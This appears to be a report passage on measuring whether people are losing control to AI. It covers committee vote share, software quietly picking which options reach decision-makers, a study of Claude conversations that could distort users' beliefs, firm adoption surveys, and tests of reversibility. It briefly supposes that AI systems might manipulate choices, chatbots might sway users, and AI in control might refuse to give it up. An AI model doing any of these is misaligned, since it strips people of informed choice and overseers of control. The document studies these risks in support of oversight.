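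Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human agency: people can lose seats in decision-making, AI systems can gain seats, or AI systems can control which options reach the people who decide. People can lose influence even if they all keep their seats. For example, if a committee of five people adds two AIs, a majority becomes four out of seven, and only 5 of the 35 possible four-member majorities are all human.

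The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition can decide every choice. The committee would reach this state if a new rule let one member decide everything. That member could be a human dictator, so researchers would also need to check who belongs to the coalition.

Counting coalitions leaves out how the members vote. Suppose three people and two AIs each vote at random. Each member is on the winning side about 69% of the time. If the two AIs run on the same model and always vote together, they win 87.5% of the time, because they lose only when all three people oppose them. Each person's share of wins falls to 62.5%, although the mix of members has not changed.

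### Requiring a minimum number of people

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The committee of two people and three AIs could meet such a requirement by raising its threshold from three votes to four, so that the AIs could no longer pass anything without a person's vote.

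Together, the people could block a new decision, but they would need two AI votes to pass anything, including the reversal of an old decision. If the committee had already handed a power station's controls to software, the rule would make that decision harder to undo. To keep such decisions reversible, the committee would need a different rule, such as one that let the people withdraw an AI's authority without any AI votes.

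Requiring a minimum number of people also does little to maintain human control if those people approve whatever the software recommends. When researchers gave radiologists wrong suggestions, many accepted them.

### When software chooses the options

Software can influence a committee without having a vote. Suppose five people must choose how to protect a town from floods, and their preferences are as follows:

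| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Sea wall | Wetland | Moving homes |
| Two | Wetland | Moving homes | Sea wall |
| One | Moving homes | Sea wall | Wetland |

The software presents two of the three options. If it leaves out moving homes, the sea wall beats the wetland by three votes to two. If it leaves out the sea wall, the wetland beats moving homes by four to one. If it leaves out the wetland, moving homes beats the sea wall by three to two. The software can therefore get any of the three results, even though people hold every seat and all ten minimal coalitions consist only of people.

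In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the options AI had excluded. Human chairs and secretaries have always had some of this power. Members can limit it by proposing their own options, which would also work against software if they knew enough to think of any. A committee could test its software by having people independently list the options for a sample of decisions and comparing their lists with the software's.

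Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI has authority over. Override rates can be ambiguous. If software is wrong in 5% of cases and staff correct four-fifths of the errors, they override it 4% of the time. A later fall to 0.8% could mean that the software's error rate has dropped to 1% and staff still correct four-fifths of the errors, or that the software is still wrong 5% of the time and staff now correct only 16% of its errors. Planting known errors would show which is true.

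RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

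Under one definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs above nature. It might also draft a public comment for her that fails to express her view.

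To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating passes even when the human chose "severe".

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values. They also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user expressing regret.

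| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

In the clearest cases of regret, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then felt the words were not their own. Most users who adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret. The researchers expect their counts to be too low, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

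About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

To study longer-term trends, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of the sample. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also have changed the sample, since users had fewer basic mistakes to complain about.

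Users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted distorted beliefs, but much lower when there were signs that they had acted against their values. Training an AI only to win immediate approval could therefore make disempowerment worse. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, software that scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answers did not greatly change the share that were disempowering.

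These findings may not apply to other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different users. The researchers also couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. Even a perfect study of Claude's users would reveal little about who controls the economy, because a ministry that automated all its offices might leave no trace in consumer conversations.

The definition is also narrower than control. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values counts as empowered, though he can't leave. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their values, but people may need other skills to take a decision back from a machine. Sharma and colleagues accept that the loss of influence Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

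They suggest one way the two could be linked. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. Their data do not test this conjecture.

### How many firms use AI

The best regular data on firms' AI use come from the US Census Bureau, which asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the earlier results, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, compiles the later ones.

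| Period | What the Bureau asked about | Firms that said yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | About 10% |
| 3 to 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 21 September to 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| 19 October to 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

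The jump in November 2025 came when the Census Bureau broadened its survey question (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". In the first survey with the new term, the share of firms that did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6% to 13.9% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*), but nobody has shown that the new term caused the rise.

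The most reliable trend is therefore the increase from 17.3% to 24.6%, during which the question stayed the same. It roughly matches what firms expected. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of them said they would be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Other ways of measuring AI use give very different figures:

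- **By number of workers:** *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% if larger firms count for more in proportion to their staff.
- **By asking workers:** Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.
- **By asking executives:** Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.
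- **By payments:** The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. This figure appears to come from customers of the payments company Ramp, who may not be typical.

Adoption is also rising in Germany, where 37% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Presse Augsburg's *Immer mehr Unternehmen nutzen KI* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure was 73%. Across the OECD, 20.3% of firms and 52.1% of large ones used AI in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

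These figures don't measure how many decisions firms have delegated to software. A bakery that asked a chatbot to improve an advert would answer yes to the Census Bureau's question about AI use, while a petrol station might answer no even if its older pricing software changed prices all day without anyone's approval.

### How much work firms delegate

A Goldman Sachs survey from August 2026 comes closer to measuring delegation. It covered 2,473 graduates of the bank's training programme for small businesses. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. About three-quarters of users had no formal policy on how employees could use it.

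The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% of the AI users surveyed, or about 15% of all respondents, had "agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of steps on its own. The share of users who relied on AI for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. More owners therefore use AI for advice on important decisions, though they may still make those decisions themselves. People who join a training programme may also be keener on new technology than most business owners.

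In September 2025, Anthropic reported that users handed Claude a whole task, with little discussion along the way, in 39% of conversations, up from 27% about eight months earlier. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in that research, and outsiders can't easily check the ratings. Other firms may delegate much less, because Anthropic sells Claude and its employees know it unusually well.

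### Could people take the decisions back?

Two firms can give the Census Bureau the same answer about their AI use but differ in whether they could stop using it. Suppose software approves all 3,000 orders a day at each of two wholesalers, and a person would need four minutes for each order. Without the software, each firm would need 25 people working eight hours a day. The first still employs 30 trained buyers in other roles, so it could switch back tomorrow. The second has kept only five, who could handle 600 orders a day, or a fifth of the total.

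Asking firms how much they need AI doesn't show whether people have lost control of it either. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports a finding by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that 78% of small businesses using AI thought limiting their access would slow their growth. They would probably say the same about mobile phones, and a firm can still choose to give up AI even if it would lose money by doing so.

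Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could return decision-making to humans, including whether they still have the expertise to do so. Boudreaux gives three reasons they might fail: AI systems in control might not give it up, people might have lost the skills, and removing AI from many connected systems could be too costly and complex. A firm could learn about its skills and costs by switching its software off for a day, but it would learn less about whether a more powerful AI would resist.

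Repeated tests of this kind would be much better evidence of a loss of control than adoption figures:

| Test | Evidence of lost control | Evidence of continued control |
|---|---|---|
| Plant errors in AI recommendations | Reviewers miss more of them each year | Reviewers keep catching most of them |
| Switch the software off | Staff cannot do the essential work | Staff resume it at a bearable cost |
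| Have people list the options independently | AI regularly leaves out options that people would have chosen | AI's list includes them |
| Follow what happens after a court, vote or board orders a change | The automated system carries on much as before | The system changes and the change lasts |

Evidence that a society was losing control would be stronger if many organisations failed tests of human control, kept failing after they tried to improve, and could not replace the automated system with one that people could manage. One failed test would not show this, because the cause could be a badly run firm or a badly written court order.

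Some regulators already require part of this preparation. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers they rely on for critical work. But a bank can meet this requirement with a plan to switch to another supplier's software, without showing that its staff could do the work themselves.
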